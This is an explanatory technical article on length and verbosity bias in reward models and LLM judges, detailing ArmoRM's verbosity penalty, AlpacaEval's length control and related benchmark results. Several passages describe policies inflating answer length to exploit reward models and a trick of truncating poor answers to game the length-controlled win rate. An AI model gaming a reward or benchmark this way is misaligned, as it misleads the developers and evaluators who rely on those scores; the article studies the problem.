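# How ArmoRM Corrects for Verbosity Bias in Reward Models

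## Why do reward models and AI judges prefer longer answers?

ArmoRM is an open reward model that Haoxiang Wang, Wei Xiong, Tengyang Xie, Han Zhao and Tong Zhang published in 2024. A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number, which chatbot developers use as a stand-in for human approval. Such models tend to score long answers higher than their quality warrants. Researchers call this length bias, or verbosity bias when they mean wordiness rather than word count. ArmoRM corrects for it by rating the verbosity of each answer and subtracting a multiple of that rating from its other scores. Benchmarks in which one language model judges another's answers have also needed corrections, because the judges often have the same bias.

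### From preference pairs to a trained policy

A reward model usually learns from comparisons. Each item in its training data holds a prompt x, an answer that somebody preferred and an answer that somebody rejected. The standard way to turn these choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If R(x, y) is the score of answer y, then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp R(x, y₁) / (exp R(x, y₁) + exp R(x, y₂))

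The probability that one answer is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give even odds, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The network isn't given the reasons for those choices, so any trait that is more common among preferred answers will raise the score, whether that trait is being accurate or having more paragraphs.

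Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then puts the reward model to work. A language model, the policy, writes answers to many prompts. The reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. In the classic version, with an algorithm called PPO, the training maximizes

R(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

where π is the current policy and π₀ the policy before this stage of training. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting point, and β sets its strength. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, give the reason for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only for answers like those it has seen, and a policy that strays too far can collect high scores for bad text.

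### Length as a shortcut

Shen and colleagues treat length as a confounder. Annotators tend to prefer longer text, length correlates with quality in the data, and a network can learn to detect length far more easily than correctness. When they plotted an ordinary reward model's scores for 4,000 answers against length, the scores rose with length.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues provided the fullest early evidence in *A Long Way to Go* (2023), where they measured the bias at each stage of the process. They trained reward models and policies from Llama-7B, a small open language model, on three datasets. WebGPT has 19,600 human-labeled comparisons of answers to open questions. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from the technical forum Stack Exchange, ranked by upvotes. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of dialogue replies that a language model wrote under better and worse instructions.

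| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean answer length before and after PPO, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
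| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The first two rows are surprising. In WebGPT, the longer answer won only slightly more than half the time, yet the reward model's scores correlated closely with length. Singhal and colleagues looked for the cause by examining how the reward models learned individual training pairs. On most pairs, the models never became confident either way. The confident predictions were concentrated on pairs where the longer answer had won, and when a model was confidently wrong, it had nearly always scored the longer answer higher. A small set of easy examples that favored length therefore seems to have influenced the scores far out of proportion to its size. Balancing the lengths in the training data did not always help much. On RLCD, it only lowered the correlation between score and length from 0.67 to 0.62.

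To find the share of the gain that was unrelated to length, the researchers sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or a piece of one) and checked how much rewards rose within each band. On WebGPT they hardly rose, and nearly all the improvement came from answers moving to longer bands. The share unrelated to length was higher on Stack, partly because answers there were already close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

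For the last row, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only by how close they came to a target length. The resulting policy did about as well as one trained on the learned reward, so the learned reward models added very little beyond what a length score provides. The win rates come from simulated annotators, which are language models and may themselves prefer long answers, but that preference probably doesn't fully explain the results. When the longest of eight answers was picked from the untrained WebGPT policy, the chosen answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while answers from the policy trained only on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the drift penalty ruled out repetitive filler, so the policy had to write more descriptive answers to make them longer.

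The problem persists with newer models and algorithms. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models with GRPO, a popular successor to PPO, using Skywork-Reward-V2 as the reward model. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. That division turns a slight edge for longer answers into a full-sized training signal whenever nothing else separates the group. The researchers tested the results on Arena-Hard, a set of user prompts with a language model as judge. LMSYS (2024), the group behind the Chatbot Arena voting site, released Arena-Hard.

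With standard GRPO and no length penalty, Qwen3-8B's average Arena-Hard answer grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens, and its score rose from 77.2 to 90.6. The higher score did not require longer answers, since a version of the training that scaled rewards down as answers grew reached 92.8 with 1,178 tokens. On a second benchmark, AlpacaEval, the smaller Qwen3-4B's answers grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens while its score fell from 40.1 to 33.9.

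### Language models as judges

Paying people to compare answers is slow, so much research relies on an LLM judge, a large language model that picks the better of two answers. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) first had GPT-4 compare answers that a single weaker model had written to three creative prompts. They showed GPT-4 each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for position. When the answers differed greatly in word count, GPT-4 almost always chose the longer one.

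That alone is weak evidence of bias, since the longer answers may have been better. So Saito and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts with human ones on a public set of dialogues. GPT-4 agreed with people most of the time when they had chosen the longer reply, but much less often when they had chosen the shorter one. The researchers measure the bias as the judge's error rate on pairs where humans preferred the shorter reply, minus its error rate on pairs where humans preferred the longer one. An unbiased judge would score zero, while GPT-4 scored 0.328 and the older GPT-3.5 scored 0.428. Humans in this dataset also tended to prefer longer replies. Saito and colleagues speculate that a judge trained on similar data might have learned this preference and exaggerated it, but they did not test this.

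Judges in recent use vary more than these two did. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of judge models, measures how much more each judge favours length than human annotators do. The difference is +11.3 points for GPT-4o-mini and +9.9 for Llama-3.3-70B, while Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini favour length slightly less than people do. The most telling cases are those where the annotators called a tie but the judge picked a winner, because the human verdict gives no reason to prefer either answer. In these cases, the judges chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish.

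### AlpacaEval and its length control

A benchmark is easy to game if its judge prefers longer answers. AlpacaEval gives 805 instructions to the model being tested and to a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. A judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo, which scores 50% by definition against its own ordinary answers, scored 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

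Their remedy estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. It leaves the judge alone and works on the verdicts afterwards. First, a logistic regression predicts each verdict from three terms:

P(m beats b on x) = logistic( (θₘ − θ_b) + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ )

Here m is the tested model, b is the baseline, and the θ term measures the general difference in strength between them. In the middle term, Δ is the difference in length between the two answers and s is its standard deviation. The tanh function flattens for large values, so the first few hundred extra characters count more than the next few hundred. φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict for this model. The last term accounts for some instructions being harder than others, with γₓ as the difficulty of instruction x.

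The second step removes the middle term from the fitted regression, which is the same as setting the length difference to zero. The formula then gives a new win probability for each instruction, and the average of these is the length-controlled win rate. A model compared with itself still gets 50%.

Someone could game the procedure by cutting all of a model's poor answers down to a few characters, because the regression would attribute the losses to length and discount them. In a test with GPT-4 answers, this raised the score from 3.7% to 25.9%. Dubois and colleagues therefore added weak regularization on φ, which lowered the score to 12.2%.

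With length control, the concise and detailed versions of GPT-4 Turbo scored 41.9% and 51.6%, a far narrower spread than before. Open models trained with RLHF mostly fell on the leaderboard, while terse proprietary models rose, including an older GPT-4 version that climbed 20 places. The rankings also moved closer to those of Chatbot Arena, where users vote between answers from two anonymous models. The Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings match on a scale from −1 to 1, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. That comparison covers 38 models, and the improvement falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). The correlation also depends on which models are ranked. LMSYS reported about 0.91 for the length-controlled version on 20 leading models.

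Length-controlled win rates are still somewhat sensitive to length. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* reports that the controlled win rate of the June 2023 version of GPT-4 ranged from 21.6% to 33.8% depending on whether its instructions asked for brevity or detail. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) tested this more finely with a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained to obey word limits. Changing only the limit in the prompt moved the controlled win rate between 23% and 29%, roughly from the level of the original Llama model to that of the stronger Mistral Medium. Part of that difference may reflect the quality of the answers, since an answer under a very tight limit has to leave things out. Either way, a developer can still gain several points on a leaderboard by choosing the right length.

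AlpacaEval is still used in late 2026, mainly in research on training from preferences. *LSC-DPO* (2026) uses the length-controlled win rate as its main metric on the benchmark because such training can make answers longer. *AERO* (2026) and *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) use AlpacaEval as their main external test, and one of the latter's training sets has ArmoRM in its name. The public leaderboard, however, was last officially updated in December 2024, according to *What is AlpacaEval?*, a glossary page from the vendor Klu. Researchers also now use other judges and baselines, and *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) warns that nobody has established the 0.98 correlation for these altered set-ups.

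### When the longer answer is better

Longer answers are sometimes better, since they may cover points that shorter ones leave out. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) split the quality of an answer into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers qualities that do not depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and tone. Information mass is the amount of content, which they estimate with conditional entropy, a measure of how much a text adds beyond what is predictable from the prompt.

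Further tests varied length and content separately, with GPT-4 as both writer and judge. Repeating the same answer three times made it much longer without adding information, and its win rate against the original fell below 50%. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail lost heavily, but longer answers won when the instruction asked for thorough coverage. The judge in these tests responded mainly to content, and length mattered because longer answers usually contain more of it.

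The last column of the table shows how human raters judged the same kinds of answer when the opposing answer was of similar length.

| GPT-4's instruction | Humans | LLM judge, raw | LLM judge, length-controlled | Humans, similar lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% |

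People liked the detailed answers about as much as the judge did, and the raw win rates are all within about five points of the human ones. The length-controlled rates are off by as much as 24 points. Hu and colleagues conclude that correcting for length after the fact is unreliable. That is somewhat harsh, because the controlled rate is meant to estimate what would happen at equal lengths, so the last column is a fairer comparison. The largest gap from that column is only 9.5 points. It occurs for the detailed, relevant and logical answers, which people rated highest and whose win rate the length control lowered the most.

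Measurements of bias in reward models have the same problem. Hu and colleagues had ten widely used reward models score concise, ordinary and detailed answers from GPT-4. All ten scored the detailed answers highest and the concise ones lowest. Hu and colleagues present this as length bias, but their human raters ranked the answers in the same order, and a reward model that judged only content could have done so too.

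Testing whether a judge prefers length or content requires pairs of answers in which the two diverge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) built such pairs for five LLM judges by adding filler to some answers and cutting others short. All five judges chose the complete answer over the truncated one in at least 88% of cases. When an answer was padded with filler, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o marked it down, while other judges still favoured the longer text.

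## How does ArmoRM take verbosity out of its scores?

ArmoRM's treatment of verbosity grew out of an earlier project, in which users decided for themselves how much a wordy answer should lose. Four of ArmoRM's five creators worked on it. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, introduced Directional Preference Alignment, a way of training one language model to suit people with different tastes. Their reward model scored helpfulness and verbosity separately, each from 0 to 100, and combined the two as

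R = w₁ · helpfulness + w₂ · verbosity

The user supplies the weights w₁ for helpfulness and w₂ for verbosity, whose squares must sum to 1. With weights of 0.8 and −0.6, for example, an answer that scores one point higher on verbosity needs another 0.75 points of helpfulness to keep the same overall score. In training, the researchers sampled weights between (1, 0), which ignores verbosity, and (0.71, −0.71), which subtracts as much for a point of verbosity as it adds for a point of helpfulness. They saw no need for positive weights on verbosity because the two scores correlate, so a policy trained for helpfulness becomes wordier anyway.

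Wang, Xiong and colleagues name this project as their motivation in ArmoRM's model card, *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model*. ArmoRM keeps the project's separate scores and the option of counting verbosity against an answer. But a general-purpose reward model has no user to set how much verbosity should weigh against the other scores, so ArmoRM derives that weight from data.

### From an answer to 19 scores

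Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) describe ArmoRM in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They built it on Llama-3 8B, an open language model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. They used a version already trained as a reward model with the Bradley-Terry method, and froze its weights. The frozen model turns a prompt and answer into 4,096 numbers, taken from its last layer at the final token. A linear layer then computes a score for each of the 19 objectives as a weighted sum of those numbers.

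The researchers fitted the linear layer to ratings from eight datasets by minimizing the squared error between predicted and actual ratings. Because the backbone was frozen, this was ordinary linear regression, which they ran on a CPU.

| Dataset | Rated examples | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 35,000 | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | Overall score, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
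| BeaverTails | 30,000 | Safety |
| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | Code complexity, style, explanation, instruction following, readability |
| Prometheus | 200,000 | Overall score |
| Argilla-Capybara | 15,000 | Overall quality |
| Argilla-OpenOrca | 13,000 | Score from a judge model |
| Argilla-Math-Preference | 2,400 | Shares UltraFeedback's instruction following |

Each example has ratings only for its own dataset's objectives, and the regression skips missing ratings. The model therefore learns the verbosity objective only from HelpSteer, which supplies about 6% of the examples. Wang and colleagues rescaled all ratings to lie between 0 and 1. They kept similar objectives separate, such as helpfulness in HelpSteer and helpfulness in UltraFeedback, because the datasets used different instructions and different raters. People rated HelpSteer, while GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback.

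### What the verbosity objective measures

To build NVIDIA's HelpSteer dataset, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) had one of the chip maker's language models write four answers to each of about 10,000 prompts. About 200 annotators in the United States then rated the answers from 0 to 4 on the five qualities in the table.

For verbosity, 0 means an answer is as concise as it can be, 2 that its length is about average for the request, and 4 that it is particularly long, wordy or detailed. The annotators had to judge this against what the user would expect. A bare "yes" to a yes-or-no question is succinct, but an answer that restates the question and adds an explanation is verbose. Two answers with the same word count can therefore get different ratings.

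This definition suits a correction because it rates length relative to the request. A 400-word answer to a request for an essay need not count as verbose, so a penalty on the rating need not lower its score. But the rating doesn't separate padding from substance, since an answer can earn a 4 under the guidelines through either repetition or "rich and insightful detail".

The ratings are also somewhat noisy, and only one annotator rated each HelpSteer answer. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used at least three annotators per answer for a successor dataset, and they agreed only modestly on verbosity. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they started at 0.34 and reached 0.55 after clearer guidelines and heavy filtering, compared with 0.79 for helpfulness. The original HelpSteer answers were also short, averaging 497 characters, or less than a third of a page,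 and ArmoRM has to apply what it learned from them to much longer texts.

### Why the weights pass the bias on

ArmoRM combines its 19 scores into a single number with weights that depend on the prompt, since safety matters greatly for a prompt that invites a dangerous answer and hardly at all for a math problem. A gating layer, a small network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units, sets these weights. Its input is the backbone's features at the end of the prompt, before the answer begins, so all answers to a prompt get the same weights.

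The gating layer ends with a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to 1. The configuration that the open-source project RLHFlow released with the model sets the softmax temperature to 10, which spreads the weights more evenly than the usual 1.

Positive weights are easy to interpret, but they cannot cancel a bias that the objectives share. Write V for the verbosity objective's score, rᵢ for the score on objective i and gᵢ for its weight. For fixed weights, the covariance of the combined score with verbosity is

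Cov(Σ gᵢ rᵢ, V) = Σ gᵢ Cov(rᵢ, V)

This is a weighted average of the individual covariances. Wang and colleagues report that most of the objectives correlate highly with verbosity, so the average will normally be positive too. A negative weight on V could offset it, but a softmax can't produce negative weights.

Averaging objectives can even strengthen the correlation with verbosity. If two objectives with equal spread each correlate at 0.6 with verbosity and at 0.5 with each other, their average correlates at 0.69 with verbosity, because some of the variation unrelated to verbosity cancels out.

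### Subtracting verbosity

ArmoRM's remedy is to adjust every objective before the gating layer weights it:

rᵢ′ = rᵢ − λᵢ V

The penalty coefficient λᵢ is different for each objective. Wang and colleagues choose it so that, across a set of reference data,

Corr(rᵢ′, V) = 0

The final score is then

R = Σ gᵢ(x) rᵢ′

where x is the prompt. For the reference data they use UltraFeedback, and for the correlation they use Spearman's version, which ignores the distances between scores.

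With the ordinary Pearson correlation, λᵢ has a simple formula. A correlation is zero when the covariance is zero, and

Cov(rᵢ − λᵢ V, V) = Cov(rᵢ, V) − λᵢ Var(V)

Setting the right-hand side to zero gives

λᵢ = Cov(rᵢ, V) / Var(V) = ρᵢ σᵢ / σ_V

Here ρᵢ is the correlation of objective i with verbosity, and σᵢ and σ_V are the standard deviations of the objective and verbosity scores. λᵢ is also the slope of the regression line that predicts the objective from verbosity. The adjusted score therefore measures how good an answer is compared with typical answers of the same verbosity.

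Suppose that helpfulness and verbosity have a correlation of 0.6 on the reference data, with standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.10 respectively. Then λ = 0.6 × 0.15 / 0.10 = 0.9, so the correction subtracts 0.9 points from the helpfulness score for each point of verbosity.

| Invented answer | Helpfulness | Verbosity | Adjusted helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 − 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.33 |
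| Long | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.68 − 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.23 |

The long answer starts 0.08 ahead and ends up 0.10 behind after the correction. It would win only if its helpfulness exceeded 0.78. In the reference data, an answer that is 0.20 more verbose is typically 0.18 more helpful, but this one is only 0.08 more helpful.

According to the model card, multiplying a score by 5 and subtracting 0.5 converts it back to HelpSteer's rating scale. On that scale, the short answer has a verbosity rating of 1 ("pretty short") and the "long" answer only 2 ("average length"). With λ at 0.9, this one-point difference lowers the longer answer's score by the same amount as a 0.9-point drop in its helpfulness rating.

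Spearman's correlation has no such formula, so λᵢ has to be found by a search, which is easy in principle. As λᵢ grows, the more verbose answer in any pair can only fall in score relative to the other, so the rank correlation can only fall, and a simple search will find where it crosses zero. If the scores follow a joint normal distribution, the result is the same as in the Pearson case. On a finite dataset, the rank correlation changes in small jumps as answers change rank, so it may skip over zero, though on a dataset as large as UltraFeedback it would still come very close. Wang and colleagues state the condition as an equality in their paper, but don't describe the search or list the coefficients.

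Wang and colleagues trained the gating layer last, on the adjusted scores, with everything else frozen. They used about a million preference pairs from ten datasets and the Bradley-Terry formula, with R multiplied by a factor that starts at 100 and is adjusted during training. The factor is needed because the scores lie close together. At 100, it turns a lead of 0.01 into a full point. The training code has been public since September 2024 in RLHFlow's code repository, *RLHF-Reward-Modeling* (2024).

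### Verbosity's net weight

Verbosity is one of the 19 objectives, so the adjustment applies to it too. Its adjusted score is V − λV, which is perfectly correlated with V when λ is below 1 and perfectly anticorrelated when λ is above 1. Only λ = 1 removes the correlation, because it makes the adjusted score zero for every answer. The gating layer can still put weight on verbosity in that case, but this shrinks the scores of all answers to the prompt by the same factor and doesn't change their order.

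Collecting the remaining terms gives

R = Σ gᵢ rᵢ − (Σ gᵢ λᵢ) V

where both sums run over the 18 other objectives. Verbosity ends up with a net weight of −Σ gᵢ λᵢ. As long as the penalty coefficients are positive, this weight can never rise above zero, whatever the prompt. The gating layer can soften the penalty for prompts that call for long answers by moving weight to objectives with a small λ, but it cannot turn the penalty into a reward. An objective that correlated negatively with verbosity would, if the condition is taken literally, get a negative λ and so have some verbosity added back.

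In the version of the paper that Wang and colleagues published at the EMNLP conference, a diagram of the model shows this with made-up numbers, giving helpfulness a weight of 0.8 and verbosity a weight of −0.2. The model card has real numbers for one prompt, a request for synonyms of "beautiful". These are the three largest of the 19 final coefficients, ignoring their signs:

| Objective | Coefficient |
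|---|---|
| Code complexity | 0.19922 |
| Verbosity | −0.10864 |
| UltraFeedback instruction following | 0.07861 |

The verbosity coefficient for this prompt is −Σ gᵢ λᵢ. If the gating weights sum to 1, as the paper specifies, the average penalty coefficient is about 0.11, counting the verbosity objective's own share as zero. That is much smaller than the 0.9 in the invented example, but the penalty still matters because the weights on the other objectives are small too. An answer that is one HelpSteer point more verbose loses about 0.022. To offset that through instruction following alone, it would have to gain 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. In practice, several objectives would probably rise together, so each would need to rise less.

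The example also weakens the claim that such a model is easy to interpret. The largest coefficient is for code complexity, although the question has nothing to do with code. ArmoRM also predicts a verbosity rating of 1.3 for the sample answer, a bare list of nine words, which the human annotator rated 2.

### What zero correlation leaves open

If every adjusted objective has zero Pearson correlation with verbosity, so does any sum of them with fixed weights. ArmoRM uses neither Pearson's correlation nor fixed weights, so this guarantee doesn't apply to it.

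The gating layer's weights vary with the prompt, but the zero-correlation condition pools answers to all prompts in the reference data. An adjusted objective can therefore meet the condition while rising with verbosity on some prompts and falling with it on others. For example, half the prompts might ask for explanations and half for quick facts, with the same spread of verbosity in each half. If adjusted helpfulness rises by 0.3 per unit of verbosity on explanations and falls by 0.3 on facts, its overall correlation with verbosity is zero. Suppose the gating layer gives helpfulness a weight of 0.8 on explanations and 0.2 on facts, and the remaining weight goes to an objective unrelated to verbosity on either kind of prompt. The final score then rises by 0.24 per unit of verbosity on explanations and falls by only 0.06 on facts, so more verbose answers again score higher overall.

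That may be welcome where users want explanations. It is less welcome if the correlation returns because the preferred answers in the preference pairs used to train the gating layer tend to be longer. Weights that favor objectives still linked to length will then fit those pairs better.

Spearman's correlation causes a separate problem, which arises even with fixed weights. Rank correlations do not add up the way covariances do. Here is an extreme case with four invented answers:

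| Verbosity | Adjusted objective A | Adjusted objective B | Average of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.250 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.300 |
| 0.6 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.350 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.425 |

A and B each have a Spearman correlation of exactly zero with verbosity, yet their average puts the answers in perfect order of verbosity. Such an extreme result is unlikely with 18 objectives and many thousands of answers, but the condition still allows a weaker correlation because it does not constrain the final score R. Measuring R's correlation with verbosity would show whether one exists.

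The choice of reference data matters too, because the right λ depends on how strongly quality and verbosity correlate in the answers being scored. Human ratings of helpfulness and verbosity had a correlation of 0.26 in HelpSteer but 0.06 in HelpSteer2, where stronger models wrote most of the answers. With the published standard deviations, the Pearson formula gives λ = 0.27 for HelpSteer and 0.10 for HelpSteer2, so a coefficient fitted to HelpSteer would penalize verbosity in HelpSteer2 almost three times too heavily. In the invented example with λ = 0.9, if the correlation in a new set of answers were 0.3 instead of 0.6, the adjustment would turn it into −0.3, and the model would favor terse answers about as strongly as it had favored wordy ones before.

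Finally, a score can be uncorrelated with the verbosity objective and still correlate with length. The two measures differ even in the human data from HelpSteer, where helpfulness had a correlation of 0.26 with the verbosity rating and 0.20 with the number of characters. Suppose an objective has a correlation of 0.6 with both verbosity and length, which have a correlation of 0.8 with each other. Removing the correlation with verbosity then lowers the correlation with length to 0.15. This removes most of the length bias, but a policy trained on the score could still gain a little by writing more.

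## How well did the correction work in ArmoRM itself?

Wang and colleagues tested ArmoRM on RewardBench, then the only benchmark designed for reward models. Its core is 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and a reward model earns a point whenever it scores the better one higher. These prompts fall into four categories. Chat covers everyday requests, and Chat Hard includes adversarial pairs in which the worse answer looks attractive. Safety has pairs where the better answer is a refusal and pairs where it isn't. Reasoning includes correct code paired with buggy versions. A fifth category, taken from older test sets, counts half as much as each of the others.

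| Category | FsfairX (ArmoRM's backbone) | ArmoRM with fixed weights | ArmoRM with its gating layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 83.6 | 84.9 | 89.0 |
| Chat | 99.4 | 99.4 | 96.9 |
| Chat Hard | 65.1 | 62.3 | 76.8 |
| Safety | 87.8 | 90.2 | 92.2 |
| Reasoning | 86.4 | 92.5 | 97.3 |
| Older sets | 74.9 | 75.3 | 74.3 |

ArmoRM beat FsfairX, a standard Bradley-Terry model, by 5.4 points overall and by 11.7 on Chat Hard. It came within 0.3 points of an NVIDIA reward model built on Nemotron-4 340B, which is more than 40 times as large, and it outscored GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 84.2 as a judge. Other models soon overtook ArmoRM, and *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best score had reached 92.7 by August 2024.

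### The missing comparison

Wang and colleagues ran only one ablation, a test that removes or replaces part of a system to find out what that part contributes. They replaced the gating layer with one set of learned weights for all prompts, which gave the scores in the table's "fixed weights" column. Both versions subtract verbosity, so the comparison shows what gating adds to a model that already has the penalty.

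Gating accounts for 4.1 of the 5.4 points. The other 1.3 points are the combined effect of all the differences between the fixed-weight version and FsfairX, including the 19 separate scores, the learned weights and the verbosity penalty. Wang and colleagues published no version without the penalty, so these figures don't show whether the penalty helped, or by how much. They also didn't report how closely the final score correlated with length before and after the correction.

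On Chat Hard, the fixed-weight version scored 2.8 points lower than FsfairX even with the penalty in place, which is a discouraging hint about how well the correction worked. Perhaps the 19 scores rewarded verbosity more than FsfairX did, and the penalty made up only part of the loss. Or perhaps the penalty had little effect on these pairs.

Gating may also work partly through the penalty, which it can make heavier on some prompts than on others. Heavier penalties on the Chat Hard prompts could account for some of the 14.5 points that gating added there. The penalty alone probably didn't cause the drop on Chat, since the fixed-weight version also has a penalty and matched FsfairX's score of 99.4.

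### A benchmark that favors short answers

Even a clean before-and-after comparison on RewardBench would be hard to interpret. Huang and colleagues found that a rule that always picks the shorter answer gets 60% of the pairs right overall and 90% on Chat Hard, where ArmoRM scores 76.8. A reward model can therefore raise its score by losing a bias towards long answers, and raise it further by acquiring a bias towards short ones. Better judgment would also raise the score, and the total doesn't distinguish between these causes.

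Length affects these scores substantially. When Huang and colleagues corrected 33 other reward models for length after training, the RewardBench scores rose by about three points on average. A gain of that size for ArmoRM would be more than half of its lead over FsfairX.

There was a length bias to correct. Huang and colleagues looked more closely at ten leading reward models, including FsfairX but not ArmoRM. FsfairX chose the right answer in only seven of 17 pairs built to expose length bias. They also used each reward model as the judge in AlpacaEval and measured how much a language model's win rate changed when its instructions asked for brevity or detail. FsfairX scored 30.0% on their index of this sensitivity, compared with 11.0% for AlpacaEval's own length-controlled win rate. A reward model can evidently respond strongly to length in tests like these even if its scores correlate only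 modestly with length on another benchmark. On RewardBench, the correlation between FsfairX's scores and answer length was only 0.18, lower than the average of 0.29 for the 33 models.

### Right and wrong answers from the same model

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) object that benchmarks often use artificial mistakes, which differ from those in a reward model's training. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, uses questions with checkable answers in general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. They had a language model answer each question 32 times, then tested whether reward models preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one from the same batch.

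| Reward model | Coding | Average of five subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 68% | 69% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 74% | 64% |
| ArmoRM | 54% | 61% |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 49% | 61% |
| NaiveVerbosityModel | 31% | 46% |

Guessing would score 50%, so ArmoRM's average is modest, though it again performs about as well as the far larger Nemotron model. The last row is a baseline that, judging by its name, prefers the longer answer. It scores between 48% and 52% in four of the subjects, so length barely predicts correctness there. In these subjects, a length bias would lower a reward model's accuracy only by adding noise.

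On coding, however, if the baseline does pick the longer answer, the shorter program was correct in about 69% of pairs, and a rule that always chose it would beat ArmoRM by 15 points. The OffsetBias model, which is the same size as ArmoRM, beat it on coding by 20 points, and Huang and colleagues found almost no correlation between the OffsetBias model's scores and length on RewardBench (−0.04). ArmoRM may therefore still favor long answers when it scores code, which would not be surprising, because Wang and colleagues fitted the penalty to general chat data. But a model that is bad at spotting errors in code would also score close to 50%.

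Frick and colleagues also trained language models with several reward models and had Chatbot Arena users vote on the trained models' answers. Among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after training. This is a good reason to look beyond ArmoRM's accuracy and examine the answers that language models write after training with it.

### Policies that learned from ArmoRM's choices

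Wang and colleagues trained no policy in their paper, but others soon did. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) introduced a method of the same name for training a policy directly on preference pairs. The reward model labels the pairs but takes no part in the training. Meng and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write several answers to each prompt, then ranked them with a reward model. Their first release used an earlier model called PairRM. For the second release, in July 2024, they switched to ArmoRM and repeated the training with SimPO and eight other methods. These included Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the most common method of this kind, and R-DPO, a version of DPO with its own length penalty.

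The table shows the results on AlpacaEval, with lengths in characters. In each cell, the first figure is for PairRM's labels and the second for ArmoRM's.

| Training method | Answer length | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 1,825 → 1,777 | 40.5% → 47.5% | 44.7% → 53.7% |
| DPO | 1,883 → 2,000 | 37.9% → 47.5% | 40.3% → 48.2% |
| R-DPO | 1,854 → 1,933 | 37.8% → 45.8% | 41.1% → 48.0% |
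| Average of all nine methods | 1,921 → 1,883 | 33.2% → 38.8% | 34.5% → 41.6% |

Before this training, the Llama model's answers averaged 1,920 characters. With ArmoRM's labels, both win rates rose for all nine methods, while answers became shorter for seven of them and longer for DPO and R-DPO. The results were less favorable on Arena-Hard, where DPO's answers grew from 528 to 609 tokens, R-DPO's from 522 to 608, and even SimPO's from 504 to 530.

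These results show that ArmoRM's labels can improve a policy without making its answers much longer, but not that the verbosity penalty is the reason. PairRM and ArmoRM are entirely different models, and Meng and colleagues attribute the improvement to ArmoRM being the stronger of the two. They also raised two of SimPO's settings, β from 2.5 to 10 and γ from 1.4 to 3. β scales the difference between the two answers in a pair, and γ sets the margin by which the preferred answer should win. SimPO also restrains length, because it scores an answer by its average log-probability per token. DPO has no such restraint, so its results are better evidence of how the labels affect length.

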